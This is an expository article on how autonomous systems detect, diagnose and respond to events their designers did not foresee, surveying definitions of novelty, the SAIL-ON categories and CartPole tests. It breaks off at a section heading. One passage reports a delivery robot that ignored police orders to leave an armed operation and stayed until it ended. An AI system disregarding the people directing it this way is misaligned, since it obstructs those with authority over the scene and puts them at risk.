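# How autonomous systems can handle events their designers did not foresee

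## Why some events cannot be foreseen

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals with little or no human intervention. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, planetary rovers and programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Engineers prepare these systems for the conditions they can think of, but systems used in streets, factories and computer networks eventually encounter conditions that nobody thought of. Researchers in several fields study how a system should behave when that happens.

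### Autonomous systems and their surroundings

Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, calls an entity an agent if its actions affect its environment over time, and calls an agent autonomous if it operates independently and without supervision. On this account, autonomy comes in degrees. A thermostat is autonomous in one very narrow context, and a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in a somewhat broader range of contexts. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, uses a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent achieves a set of coordinated goals by its own means while adapting to variations in its environment. A thermostat does not meet this definition because it only switches a heater on and off at two fixed temperatures, and its readings need no interpretation.

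An autonomous system, however defined, repeats the same cycle. Sensors supply an observation, the agent decides on an action, and actuators (motors, brakes, a robotic arm) carry it out, which changes the surroundings and so the next observation. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, add a step before the decision, in which most sophisticated agents derive further features from the raw observation. For example, a patch of pixels becomes "a stopped lorry in this lane". A policy, meaning a rule that links situations to actions, then selects braking. The policy may come from training, planning or a programmer who wrote it by hand.

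How hard the cycle is to get right depends mostly on the system's surroundings. Sifakis compares a chess-playing robot with a self-driving car. The chess robot has one board, one opponent and rules that never change. The number of vehicles and obstacles around the car changes unpredictably from moment to moment, and traffic rules are hard to write down formally.

Chess is a closed world because the designers of a chess robot can list every kind of piece and every legal move before it plays. Classical planning programs treat their whole domain as closed. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) describes this closed-world assumption as the assumption that the agent knows every true statement about its domain. For machine learning, *AI Autonomy* (2022) writes $Y_{tr}$ for the set of classes that a system saw in training and $Y_{tst}$ for the set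 that it meets in testing or use. In a closed world $Y_{tst} \subseteq Y_{tr}$, so the system meets only classes it saw in training. In an open world $Y_{tst} - Y_{tr} \neq \emptyset$, so at least one class is new. Suppose a program has learned to sort camera images into pedestrians, bicycles and forklifts. If a horse walks past, the program is in an open world, and it will label the horse as one of the three unless it has some way to report "none of these".

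*Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022) emphasizes that the agent's knowledge is significantly incomplete, so the agent has to draw conclusions without knowing everything about the current situation or what else may happen. An open world in this sense need not contain exotic objects.

Ordinary development relies on the closed-world picture. Langley writes that the usual method, training on very large data sets, assumes that the environment will not change in important ways and that the agent's expertise will stay accurate. He imagines a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest and lists events that would each break one of these assumptions: a spider's web tangles a rotor, a large bird attacks from above, an updraught pulls the drone off course, fog cuts visibility, and humidity shorts the camera controller.

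Wray and colleagues explain why some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. An agent might meet infinitely many situations, but money and training time are finite, so developers have to limit the situations they prepare it for. A team building a self-driving car for North America, for example, may reasonably train it only to drive on the right. The agent's design scope is the range of situations in which all such assumptions hold, including those that nobody stated. A drone's specification, for instance, is unlikely to mention the assumption that there will be no spider's webs.

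### Five reasons engineers cannot predict everything

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five arguments that engineers cannot widen the design scope enough to cover everything that matters.

An autonomous system will encounter objects and other machines that people invent after it is deployed. A self-driving car designed before rental scooters reached city streets has no category for them. A software update could add the category, but the manufacturer may not have one to send, and owners do not always install updates.

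Developers sometimes leave out an unlikely event to reduce costs and rely on something else to handle it, such as help from people nearby. The machine is then as unprepared for the event as if nobody had foreseen it.

A successful product spreads around the world, and some copies end up in environments that its developers did not know or consider.

Designers cannot foresee every event in a rich environment because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables and actors. Suppose a plant yard had only thirty relevant features, each either present or absent, such as rain, a parked lorry or a worker on foot. These would give about 1.07 billion combinations, and a simulator that checked one every second would need 34 years. Real yards have more than thirty relevant features, and most of them are not simply present or absent.

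Combinations can cause trouble even when every ingredient is harmless. In 2026 a cluster of delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. Their operator, Coco, told ABC7 Los Angeles (2026), in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, that an error had made several of them reroute at the same moment as they left their station. One robot changing its route is routine. Several doing so at once, in one spot, made an obstacle. (The company did blame an error of its own, so the case is not a pure one.)

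Attackers, including criminals, hackers and foreign organizations, will look for weaknesses, which are by definition things the developers did not prepare for. Each gap that engineers close makes trouble from chance events less likely, but an attacker can search for the gaps that remain. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, expect attackers to do this systematically.

The five reasons are not equally strong. More money and travel would shrink the gaps left by skipped cases and unfamiliar places, but no amount of money would make it possible to list inventions that nobody has made yet or to test every combination. These last two reasons provide most of the support for the claim that some unpredicted events will always remain. Marron and colleagues give no figures for how many will remain or how serious they will be.

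Wray and colleagues point out that a single failure may destroy the agent or badly damage its surroundings, so learning from repeated exposure cannot be the only defence.

### Preparing for what nobody predicted

Marron and colleagues raise the objection that engineers cannot prepare a system for an event they did not expect, and reply that people cope with unexpected events all the time, sometimes well and sometimes badly. The law even requires them to. When someone gets hurt in an accident that nobody foresaw, a judge will consider what a reasonable person would have done.

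Marron and colleagues' main example is television footage from Japan in 2011, in which motorists come upon the tsunami wave, make U-turns and drive away. Presumably few of them had practised for a wave on the road. Marron and colleagues suggest that the drivers at the front had a much more general rule in the back of their minds, such as "when sensing danger, get away". Others may have heard a siren or an announcement, and some probably never saw the wave and turned round because the cars ahead did.

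According to the paper, engineers can already write rules of this general kind. The rule uses an abstract word such as "danger", and separate definitions specify which sensor readings count as danger and how the particular machine should get away, such as a U-turn for a car on a city street or perhaps just reversing for a vehicle in a plant yard. The engineer does not have to predict the tsunami, only to expect that some sort of danger will arise and give the machine a way to detect it. The paper also lists other design principles, ranging from actively probing strange objects to asking for help.

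I̶t̶ is fair to ask how much this buys.

Someone still has to define danger in advance, with the same limited foresight as before. The Japanese drivers needed no definition because they already knew what a wall of water does to a car, along with countless other facts about water and cars. A robot has to get that knowledge from somewhere. Wray and colleagues make a similar complaint about fixed emergency behaviours, which work only if the designers guessed correctly when to trigger them. *Expecting the Unexpected* reports no experiment either, and supports its claim with the comparison with people and worked examples. This makes it plausible that preparation can help, but doesn't show how much.

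A general rule such as stopping and waiting lets a robot respond to events nobody predicted, but the response can cause problems. Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, a Romanian news item that relays a report from Futurism, describes a delivery robot in Arizona that came upon an armed police operation on its way to deliver food. Officers told it to leave, but it stayed until the operation ended, and the police had to change their plan for entering the house. The robot's owners said that it had behaved as intended, by stopping and waiting safely.

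### A delivery robot and a blocked route

Marron and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an autonomous vehicle carries packages around a factory floor and the yard outside. One day a large unknown object blocks its narrow route through the yard, a situation its programming does not cover. The object might be an empty cardboard box or a plastic bag blown there by the wind, or it might be something heavy, fragile or dangerous.

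Fully handling an unforeseen event takes four stages: detection, diagnosis, response and learning. Some papers divide the work slightly differently. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, divides it into detecting, characterising and adapting to a change. Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) lists monitoring, diagnosis and repair alongside the agent's normal performance of its task.

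*Detection* means noticing that something departs from what the agent expected. The robot's map shows a clear lane, but its camera shows an object there. This mismatch is obvious, but it would be much less so if the object were a sheet of clear plastic, or if the fault were in the robot itself, which is why Langley wants the agent to monitor its own behaviour as well as its surroundings.

*Diagnosis* means working out what has changed. The robot could compare its camera image with pictures on the internet, then prod the object gently to see whether it moves. One symptom can have several causes that need different remedies. In Langley's example, a cross current or a misaligned propeller might be making an underwater vehicle keep veering to the right. The yard robot should also check whether the object is only dirt on the lens.

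*Response* is what the robot does about it. If the object is an empty box, the robot can push it aside, drive round it or, if neither works, call for help. When the response changes the plan so that the delivery can still go ahead, researchers call it adaptation. Harel and colleagues describe a related case in which emergency work blocks the usual route and the robot cannot find a detour by trial and error. A worker then needs some way to tell it to "use the handicap ramp behind building C".

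*Learning* is whatever the robot keeps for next time. It might record that light boxes can safely be pushed, or that this lane collects rubbish on windy days. The longer a change lasts, the more is worth keeping, so the robot has less to learn from a box that will be gone by the afternoon than from a new wall. Langley limits his account to changes that are reasonably stable.

The stages need not come in that order. A robot should stop as soon as it detects the object, before identifying it. Success at one stage also does not guarantee success at the next. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the computer environments in which agents built on language models were working, and found that the agents often encountered evidence of the change without diagnosing its cause.

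### Unexpected events and ordinary randomness

Designers can anticipate many of the uncertainties in the yard. They know that the robot's braking distance varies with the damp on the concrete and that workers cross its path at irregular times, so they can model this variation as a range of outcomes with probabilities. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) calls such uncertainties "known unknowns" because the computer can reason about them explicitly. "Unknown unknowns" are aspects of the world that the system's models do not capture.

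Known unknowns can be further divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty "describes the natural variability and randomness of processes" (*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, 2023). Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. The same work gives the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. Weighing the car reduces the uncertainty.

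The blocked lane may involve a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) defines as uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. If the robot's model has no category for the object in front of it, more measurements of the robot's braking distance will not add one. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) suggests as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, while ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct. It adds that an autonomous system in an open setting can never entirely disregard ontological uncertainty.

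Being improbable is different from being unexpected. The chance of being dealt a royal flush in five cards is 1 in 649,740, but a poker program's model already contains every possible hand. If the rules change so that players in one betting round may only bet everything or fold, the program's strategy may be wrong even when the cards are ordinary. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) includes a rule change of this type in its tests of poker programs with fixed strategies, and reports that even highly optimised strategies can be fragile when their assumptions fail. A system that looks only for improbable readings can therefore miss a changed rule.

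The line between foreseen and unforeseen events is not always clear. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of an agent whose model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 km, but which encounters one that travels 51 km. Strictly speaking, the model does not allow for such a missile, but the extra kilometre would probably make no difference to what the agent should do.

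## What makes an event unexpected: the competing definitions

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an unexpected event. A missile that flies one kilometre too far counts under some definitions but not others. Researchers disagree about whether an event has to affect the agent's performance, and whether it has to be new to a particular agent or only different from how the environment was before. The choice of definition determines what an alarm should report and what a fair test should contain.

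### A concept that the system lacks

Marron and colleagues base their definition on an ontology, which in computing is a catalogue of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. A factory's ontology might contain vehicles, workers, pallets and collisions. An object, event or state of one of these kinds is unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of that kind, or has one but cannot match the instance to it at run time.

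Any pallet is unexpected for a yard robot with no category for pallets, but if the robot has the category, a pallet is unexpected only when the robot fails to recognise it, perhaps because it is under a tarpaulin. So an object that the designers foresaw and prepared for can still be unexpected.

Marron and colleagues conclude that every information system is liable to an "ontological deficit", meaning that it may encounter or create objects that it has no way to interpret. How badly this goes depends partly on how the program stores information. Some programs, including traditional relational databases, can record an object only as a member of some class. Such a program will either put an unknown object in the wrong class or drop it. The alternative is to describe objects and classes separately, by their properties. In the paper's example, the class of dangerous species covers any living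 thing that has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl, and the program's record of one particular snake contains only its location and the fact that it crawls. The program can store the snake before it knows what the animal is, and can then work out that it is dangerous. (The rule is crude, since babies also crawl.)

This definition doesn't clearly cover new inventions, although they are the paper's first reason why some events will always be unpredictable. An invention that nobody has made yet is probably missing from the ontology as well, so strictly speaking the definition excludes it. Marron and colleagues do allow very general concepts such as "thing", which would include any invention. But a robot with its own category for things could match every object to it, and then no object would be unexpected.

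The definition also works better for new objects than for changed rules. If the yard becomes slippery, a robot may recognise the ground, its wheels and every obstacle, and still slide into a wall.

### A violated assumption

A definition based on assumptions handles the slippery yard more easily. It comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. The programme's call for proposals, as quoted in conference slides by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), describes novelty as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions".

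The car trained only to drive on the right is another example. In a country where traffic keeps left, it may recognise every vehicle, lane marking and pedestrian, and so have a concept for everything around it. But it has left its design scope, because its training assumed that traffic keeps right.

The quoted wording doesn't specify whose assumptions count. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, it wanted systems whose final step would be to update their own model of the world, which suggests that the assumptions belong to the agent's model. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) refers instead to the designer's assumptions. The two can differ. If everyone in a robot's training pictures wore an orange vest, the robot may have learned to treat the vest as a defining feature of a person, although its designers know that people wear other clothes. A worker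 in a grey coat would then be unexpected for the robot but not for its designers.

Holder and colleagues also require the change to degrade the agent's performance, though the quoted wording omits this condition. Langley includes the same condition when defining the problem of open-world learning, and points out that changing the colour of a landscape may not affect an agent that collects objects. The agent may well have assumed the old colour, so the change is a novelty under the quoted wording, but it is not a problem under the narrower definition unless performance drops.

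Nobody can write down all of a system's implicit assumptions, so this definition is easier to apply after something has gone wrong than before. It also doesn't measure how large a violation is.

### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) sought to provide a measure of novelty. Their framework treats three questions separately: whether the world differs from what the agent has experienced, whether the difference reaches the agent's sensors, and whether the agent notices it.

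They describe the world at time $t$ by a list of numbers $w_t$, the world state, which the agent never accesses directly. A perceptual operator $\mathcal{P}$, which consists of the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns the world state into an observation $x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t)$. The observation often contains fewer numbers than the world state. The agent combines the observation with its internal state to choose an action.

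The framework also needs a record of the past. $E_t$ contains every world state that the agent has experienced up to time $t$, whether or not the agent remembers it. A dissimilarity function $\mathcal{D}$ then gives a number, zero or more, for how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A state $\check{w}$ is a *world novelty* if

$$\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

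A new state is novel if it differs from every past state by more than a threshold $\delta_w$. Suppose a robot has driven on surfaces with friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, dissimilarity is the difference in friction, and the threshold is 0.1. A surface with a coefficient of 0.75 is not novel, because it is only 0.05 from the nearest past value, but a surface with a coefficient of 0.2 is, because it is 0.3 away.

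The same test defines *observation novelty*, but the dissimilarity function $\mathcal{D}_o$ compares sensor inputs and has its own threshold $\delta_o$. *Agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot map an observation to any of its internal states, or maps it to a state reserved for novel inputs. This definition uses no distance. A wrong answer does not count, so a program that confidently labels a horse as a pedestrian has not registered novelty.

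Whether a change counts as novel depends on the dissimilarity function and the threshold, so the same change can be novel for one task and not for another. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework to handwritten pages, where new characters, new writers and new backgrounds are all possible world novelties. A new writer matters a great deal for identifying writers, but perhaps not at all for transcribing the words.

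In general, only an oracle, meaning someone with full access to the world and to the agent's history, can say for certain that a state is a world novelty. People who design an experiment can act as the oracle because they made the change themselves, but a robot in a real yard has no oracle.

To show whether a novelty matters, Boult and colleagues add regret, the loss that an agent incurs beyond that of the best available action:

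$$\mathcal{R}(w_t, a_t) = \ell(w_t, a_t) - \ell(w_t, a_t^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $a_t$ is the action the agent took and $a_t^*$ is the best one. World regret evaluates the action using the whole world state, while observation regret uses only what the sensors could reveal. They differ because the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly.

The combinations have names, and one event can have several of them. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

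| Name | Meaning | Example with a yard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Novel in the world, in the observation and to the agent | A horse walks in and the robot reports an unknown object |
| Imperceptible | Novel in the world but not in the observation | A gas for which the robot has no sensor fills the yard |
| Faux | Not novel in the world, but novel in the observation or to the agent | Dirt on the lens makes a familiar lane look strange |
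| Ignored | Novel in the world or in the observation, but not to the agent | The robot labels the horse as a pedestrian |
| Managed | Novel in the world, with very little regret | The robot stops for the supposed pedestrian, which is also the right thing to do for a horse |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ widely | The robot chooses the best action on what it can see, and hits a wire that its sensors cannot pick up |

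Boult and colleagues advise test designers to avoid nuisance novelties or at least allow for them in the scoring. If a robot hits a wire it could not detect, the failure reveals little about its judgement. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues instead use "nuisance" for a novelty that neither helps nor blocks the agent's task.

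### A pole balanced on a cart

Boult and colleagues test the framework on CartPole, a standard simulated exercise. A pole stands on a cart, and every 0.02 seconds the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The world state includes gravity (normally 9.8), the masses of the cart and pole, the length of the pole, the strength of the push (10) and any sideways force on the cart (normally 0). The agent observes only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole.

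The agent in the example is near-optimal under normal conditions. Before each push, it simulates both possible pushes and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. The simulation uses built-in values for gravity, masses and forces that the agent never revises, so Boult and colleagues could change the world without changing the agent and observe the effect.

They first needed a dissimilarity function, and they chose prediction error. They started two worlds from the same observed state, applied the same push, and compared the observations that followed. The squared difference, averaged over a run, measures how wrong an agent from one world would be about the other. The plain distance between two lists of numbers would have depended on the choice of units, and it would have given a variable that hardly affects the pole as much weight as one that topples it. As expected, the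 prediction error grew as the push or the sideways force moved further from the value that the agent assumed.

By contrast, reasonable changes to gravity barely affected the agent's score, even though the agent was still simulating the old gravity. Changing the length of the pole or the strength of the push also had little effect, except at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the limit. The score probably held up because the agent only has to rank two options. With stronger gravity, it misjudges how fast the pole will fall, but if the pole leans to the right, pushing the cart to the right is still the better choice.

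A sideways force that the agent's simulation leaves out lowered the score, and larger forces lowered it more. The force changes which push is best, so a wrong value for it leads to wrong choices. Once the force exceeds 10, the strength of the agent's own push, no policy can keep the pole up, because even pushing against the force at every step will not cancel it.

Under the framework, the change in gravity is novel in the world and in the observation, because the cart and pole respond differently to a push. It is also ignored and managed, because the agent does not notice it and its performance does not drop. An alarm based on prediction error could go off while the agent was still doing its job well.

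By Boult and colleagues' formula, regret should fall back to about zero once the sideways force exceeds 10, because even the best possible agent drops the pole. A change that makes the task impossible would then meet the definition of a managed novelty. Yet they write that agents can ignore novelties with zero regret because such novelties do not affect performance. Judging whether a novelty is harmless therefore requires the raw score as well as regret.

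CartPole is a toy problem with only two actions, and a robot that had to choose exactly how hard to push might depend much more on having the right value for gravity. The example shows that the size of a change does not always predict its effect on performance, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

### A difference between two environments

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines a novelty as the difference between an original environment and a changed one, regardless of which agents are in them. This difference stays the same however often an agent visits the two environments. Under the Boult framework, by contrast, a state can be novel the first time an agent encounters it and familiar the second time.

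Molineaux and colleagues describe environments in T-SAL, a formal language that borrows heavily from the languages planning researchers use to specify what actions do. They define two kinds of transformation. An R-transformation changes the environment's dynamics, such as the effects of actions and events. A T-transformation changes the scenario generator, which draws starting conditions from probability distributions and sets the measure of performance.

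In CartPole, raising gravity from 9.8 to 12 would be an R-transformation, and starting every run with the pole leaning a few degrees would be a T-transformation. Boult and colleagues' CartPole measure would give the second change a dissimilarity of zero, because they designed it to disregard different starting positions in the same world.

Other researchers can repeat an explicit transformation exactly, and a program can generate new ones at random. According to Molineaux and colleagues, experts had previously built test changes by hand, for one environment at a time. They use T-SAL to formalise the categories of novelty that the SAIL-ON teams had described only informally. They concede that T-SAL leaves some "wiggle room", because people can write the same environment and change in more than one way.

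An environment-based definition has no threshold for which changes matter. Increasing a missile's range from 50 km to 51 km counts as a transformation, and so does increasing it to 50.001 km. To find out whether either change would surprise anyone, researchers have to consider an agent as well as the environment.

### Does novelty have to be relative to an agent?

Goel and colleagues argue that novelty is a relation between an agent and some aspect of its environment. For example, a mass spectrometer may be completely new to a patient with diabetes but an everyday instrument to the doctor who uses it. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, observing that nothing in the world is labelled "novel".

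Both groups also consider what an agent can derive from what it knows. An agent that knows about horses and stripes might derive the idea of a striped horse, in which case its first zebra would not be novel. Goel and colleagues write the condition for novelty as $\mathcal{K} \nvdash \nu$, meaning that the agent cannot derive the thing's representation $\nu$ from its knowledge $\mathcal{K}$. Muhammad and colleagues add that something an agent could derive in principle is still novel in practice if deriving it would take too long.

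The definitions also treat forgetting differently. Under Muhammad and colleagues' definition, the same zebra is novel every time it appears to an agent that forgets everything. Under the Boult framework, the zebra is a world novelty only the first time, because $E_t$ includes states that the agent has forgotten.

Molineaux and colleagues object that if novelty is defined relative to the agent, two agents cannot truly be compared on the same novelty unless they have had identical experiences. For example, a test team might cover a yard in snow to test two delivery robots, one that has worked through a winter in Oslo and one that has only worked in Seville. Under an agent-relative definition, only the Seville robot has faced a novelty, so the two scores measure different things. If novelty is instead a difference between environments, both robots have faced the same one and the team can rank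 them. But the ranking may be misleading, because the Oslo robot could score higher by remembering snow, without any skill at handling the unexpected.

The SAIL-ON evaluations avoided much of this problem by controlling what the agents had experienced. In the trials Holder and colleagues describe, the agent under test trains on the same ordinary data as a baseline agent, which has no special means of handling novelty. The evaluators then introduce a change they have kept secret from the agents and their designers. Because the agents have the same history, a change that is new to one is new to both, at least in terms of direct experience. Evaluators can therefore compare agents fairly under an agent-relative definition, provided they control the training.

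An outside evaluator often cannot establish which changes are new to an agent, and has little hope of doing so if the agent relies on a language model trained on much of the public web. The evaluator can still specify exactly how the environment changed, so the environment-based definition is more practical here. However, a high score under that definition does not show that the agent coped with something unfamiliar to it.

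The same change can also be harder for one agent than for another with equal experience. Holder and colleagues report that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities, and that some SAIL-ON agents kept performing well without adapting because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. The CartPole agent's approach similarly did not depend on gravity.

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) offers a more general definition. It replaces the three spaces of the Boult framework with one general kind of space, which researchers can use as many times as they need. An event $x$ is novel at time $t$ if it lies outside the set $X_t$ of events known at that time ($x \notin X_t$). The known set may belong to the agent, or it may be an evaluator's record of past observations. The environment-based definition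 roughly fits the same pattern, with the behaviour of the original environment as the known set. Novelty is then always relative to a known set, and most of the disagreement is about which set to use. Researchers can settle that for any particular test by stating their choice.

### Is every generative theory of novelty incomplete?

Langley proposes a generative theory, which specifies how to produce novelties. He describes an environment by its space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change them and the constraints they obey, and treats novelties as transformations of these elements. A transformation might add hailstorms, make flat space curved or change the rules of a race. Langley offered only an outline. Molineaux and colleagues supplied a formalism, which they claim is the first to describe a space of transformations "formally and completely" for a general class of environments.

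Boult and colleagues argue that any theory of this kind must be incomplete. Once someone has defined the possible worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them (one that a program could list item by item), everything on the list forms a closed world. Their own theory is implicit, because it gives a test for novelty but no procedure for generating it. They compare it to defining a shape by an equation. The equation $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 0$ lets anyone check whether a point lies on a circle, even without a procedure for drawing one.

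They are right in the narrow sense that any formal language has a limited vocabulary, and a generator cannot produce a change that its language cannot express. This doesn't contradict Molineaux and colleagues, who claim completeness only for a class of environments that their language can describe.

Supporters of generative theories can reply that a world may be closed to the theorist but open to the agent. The rule "add one" generates every whole number, including many that no one has ever thought of. Similarly, a generator with infinitely many possible changes can surprise an agent and its designers if the evaluators keep its output secret. It cannot surprise everyone, however, and Holder and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they write that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet.

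Langley replies differently in his later paper. He complains that the phrase "open-world learning" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained, which he calls unrealistic. An agent that must learn from a few examples needs some restriction on the explanations it considers. His argument concerns learning, so it does not refute the logical point, but it does suggest that a theory with no limits would be of little use to a learner.

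The most damaging reply is that the implicit theory has a similar gap. Its dissimilarity function can compare only what the world state contains. In CartPole, the world state is a short list of numbers, none of which represents a sticky patch on the track. Until somebody adds a number for stickiness, the function can't compare the patch itself, only any effects it has on the cart's motion. Boult and colleagues accept that the real world may change in ways that even the oracle's assumptions don't cover. Their theory is complete only if someone can write a dissimilarity function that handles things nobody has thought of, which is the original problem.

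It may be more useful for an operating agent to discover that its list of explanations is incomplete. Prijatelj and colleagues analyse how an agent can discover this. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the process that generates its observations, and each hypothesis is verified, falsified or still undetermined. While several hypotheses survive, the agent is uncertain which is true, and further observations may settle the matter. If the observations falsify all of them, the true explanation lies outside the set.

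Suppose a robot takes seven metres to stop and has three hypotheses about why. If the ground is wet, it should stop within two metres; if its tyres have worn down, within three; and if there is oil on the ground, within four. The robot can reject all three hypotheses without having any idea that someone has painted the yard with a new coating. Real measurements are noisy, so it could usually reject the hypotheses only with some chosen level of confidence.

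This method needs observations that contradict the hypotheses, so it cannot detect an imperceptible novelty. The proofs also cover only stationary ergodic processes, roughly those whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any sufficiently long run, so they do not directly apply to a world whose rules change while the agent is operating.

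## How unexpected events are classified

Several classifications of unexpected events are in use, and most use different criteria. Some sort events by what changed in the world. Others sort them by how they relate to the system's design, where the uncertainty came from, or whether the developers knew of the danger. The Boult framework's terms, such as "ignored" and "managed", describe whether the agent noticed a change and how much it lost. The large object blocking the yard robot's lane gets a different label under each scheme.

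### What changed: the SAIL-ON categories

A working group in the SAIL-ON programme sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) illustrates all eight of the group's categories in a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. This version has external agents (agents other than the player). Ordinary levels contain one, Air Turbulence, which pushes anything that passes through it upwards.

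| Category | What is new | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A kind or property of something without goals | Pigs or blocks have a new colour |
| Agents | A kind or property of something with goals | A fan blows objects from left to right |
| Actions | What an external agent does | Air Turbulence pushes harder than before |
| Relations | A fixed relationship between things | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
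| Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden blocks repel each other and attract everything else |
| Environments, or rules | A condition that can affect everything | Gravity pulls upwards |
| Goals | What an external agent is trying to do | Air Turbulence now aims to push objects down |
| Events | A change that no agent directly brings about | A storm begins once the first bird is dead |

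The programme's guidance for test builders, which Molineaux and colleagues reproduce, acknowledges that researchers will disagree about what counts as goal-oriented, and allows even random exploration as a goal. It also excludes new instances of a familiar type, so a second forklift in a yard that already has one is not an object novelty. The name of the sixth category has changed over time. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) calls it "rules" and defines it as constraints that affect every entity.

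The working group numbered the categories from one to eight and called the list a hierarchy. The first three concern single entities, the next two several entities at once, and the last three what the group called complex phenomena. Molineaux and colleagues say that the categories need not form a hierarchy and that they keep the word only for historical reasons. Gamage and colleagues even number interactions before relations, reversing the usual order.

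A higher category number doesn't mean a harder problem. Upside-down gravity belongs to the sixth category, but most players would notice it on their first shot. SAIL-ON teams therefore graded difficulty separately, as easy, medium or hard. According to Doctor and colleagues, these grades refer to how hard it is to adapt to a novelty.

### Changes to the dynamics and changes to the scenarios

Teams that built SAIL-ON tests interpreted the informal categories differently, so Molineaux and colleagues used T-SAL to write a formal test for each category. A researcher first describes a novelty as a list of transformations, and the tests then determine which categories it belongs to.

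T-SAL has 30 R-transformations, which change the dynamics, for example by adding an action, removing a precondition from an action or changing the probability of an event. It also has six T-transformations, which change the scenario generator.

Novelties in the same category, of the eight, can involve different kinds of transformation. A new type of object requires an R-transformation and doubling the speed at which blocks start moving is a T-transformation, but Molineaux and colleagues count both as object novelties. Action novelties always involve an R-transformation because they change an action's preconditions or effects. The action must also belong to a different type of agent from the one under test. A goal novelty always involves a T-transformation that replaces the performance calculation.

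The formal tests also distinguish environments from events more clearly than the ordinary-language definitions do. A jolt that tilts the pole in CartPole at regular intervals, whatever the agent does, is an environment novelty because only a clock triggers it. If a gravitational anomaly pulls on a cart only when the cart is moving, the agent's pushes help to trigger it, so Molineaux and colleagues class it as an event.

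An object novelty must also be relevant, meaning that the new type or property must affect the dynamics or the score. A new colour that affects neither would not qualify, although it might still confuse an agent that had learned to recognise objects by colour.

### Where the categories overlap

The working group meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, but in practice they overlap. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick and colleagues apply them to a simulated air raid in which an AI agent flies a fighter jet. The jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers.

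Chadwick and colleagues class a launcher that becomes mobile under actions, but one that becomes mobile and moves towards the jet under interactions. A sensor that breaks and sends no data comes under relations, while one that sends false data comes under interactions. They class extra launchers as an agent novelty, but an enemy jet that appears halfway through the battle as an event. This last choice seems to conflict with their definition of events as changes that no agent directly brings about, because enemy jets usually arrive on someone's orders.

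Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some novelties fit more than one category, and they put each in the category that fits best. Some of their distinctions are still useful. A sensor that stops sending data needs a different remedy from one that sends false data, since an agent can easily notice missing data but may act on false data for a long time. But an engineer would learn very little from the labels "relations" and "interactions" about which fault had occurred.

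Other researchers also classify similar changes differently. Gamage and colleagues call it an action novelty when Air Turbulence pushes harder. In CartPole, Molineaux and colleagues' example of an agent novelty is a change in how hard other agents push.

The categories still overlap when they are defined formally. Suppose an external agent's existing action gains a new effect, which changes who controls a cart. This counts as a novelty in actions and, because control is a relationship between two entities, also as a novelty in interactions. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that T-SAL allows some leeway in describing an environment, which can also change a novelty's category. If Air Turbulence switches to pushing objects down, that could be a new effect of its action or a new measure of its success, depending on the description, and the formal category would change with it. An agent that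 has learned its own description of the world might reasonably put the same novelty in yet another category.

### Where the event falls relative to the design

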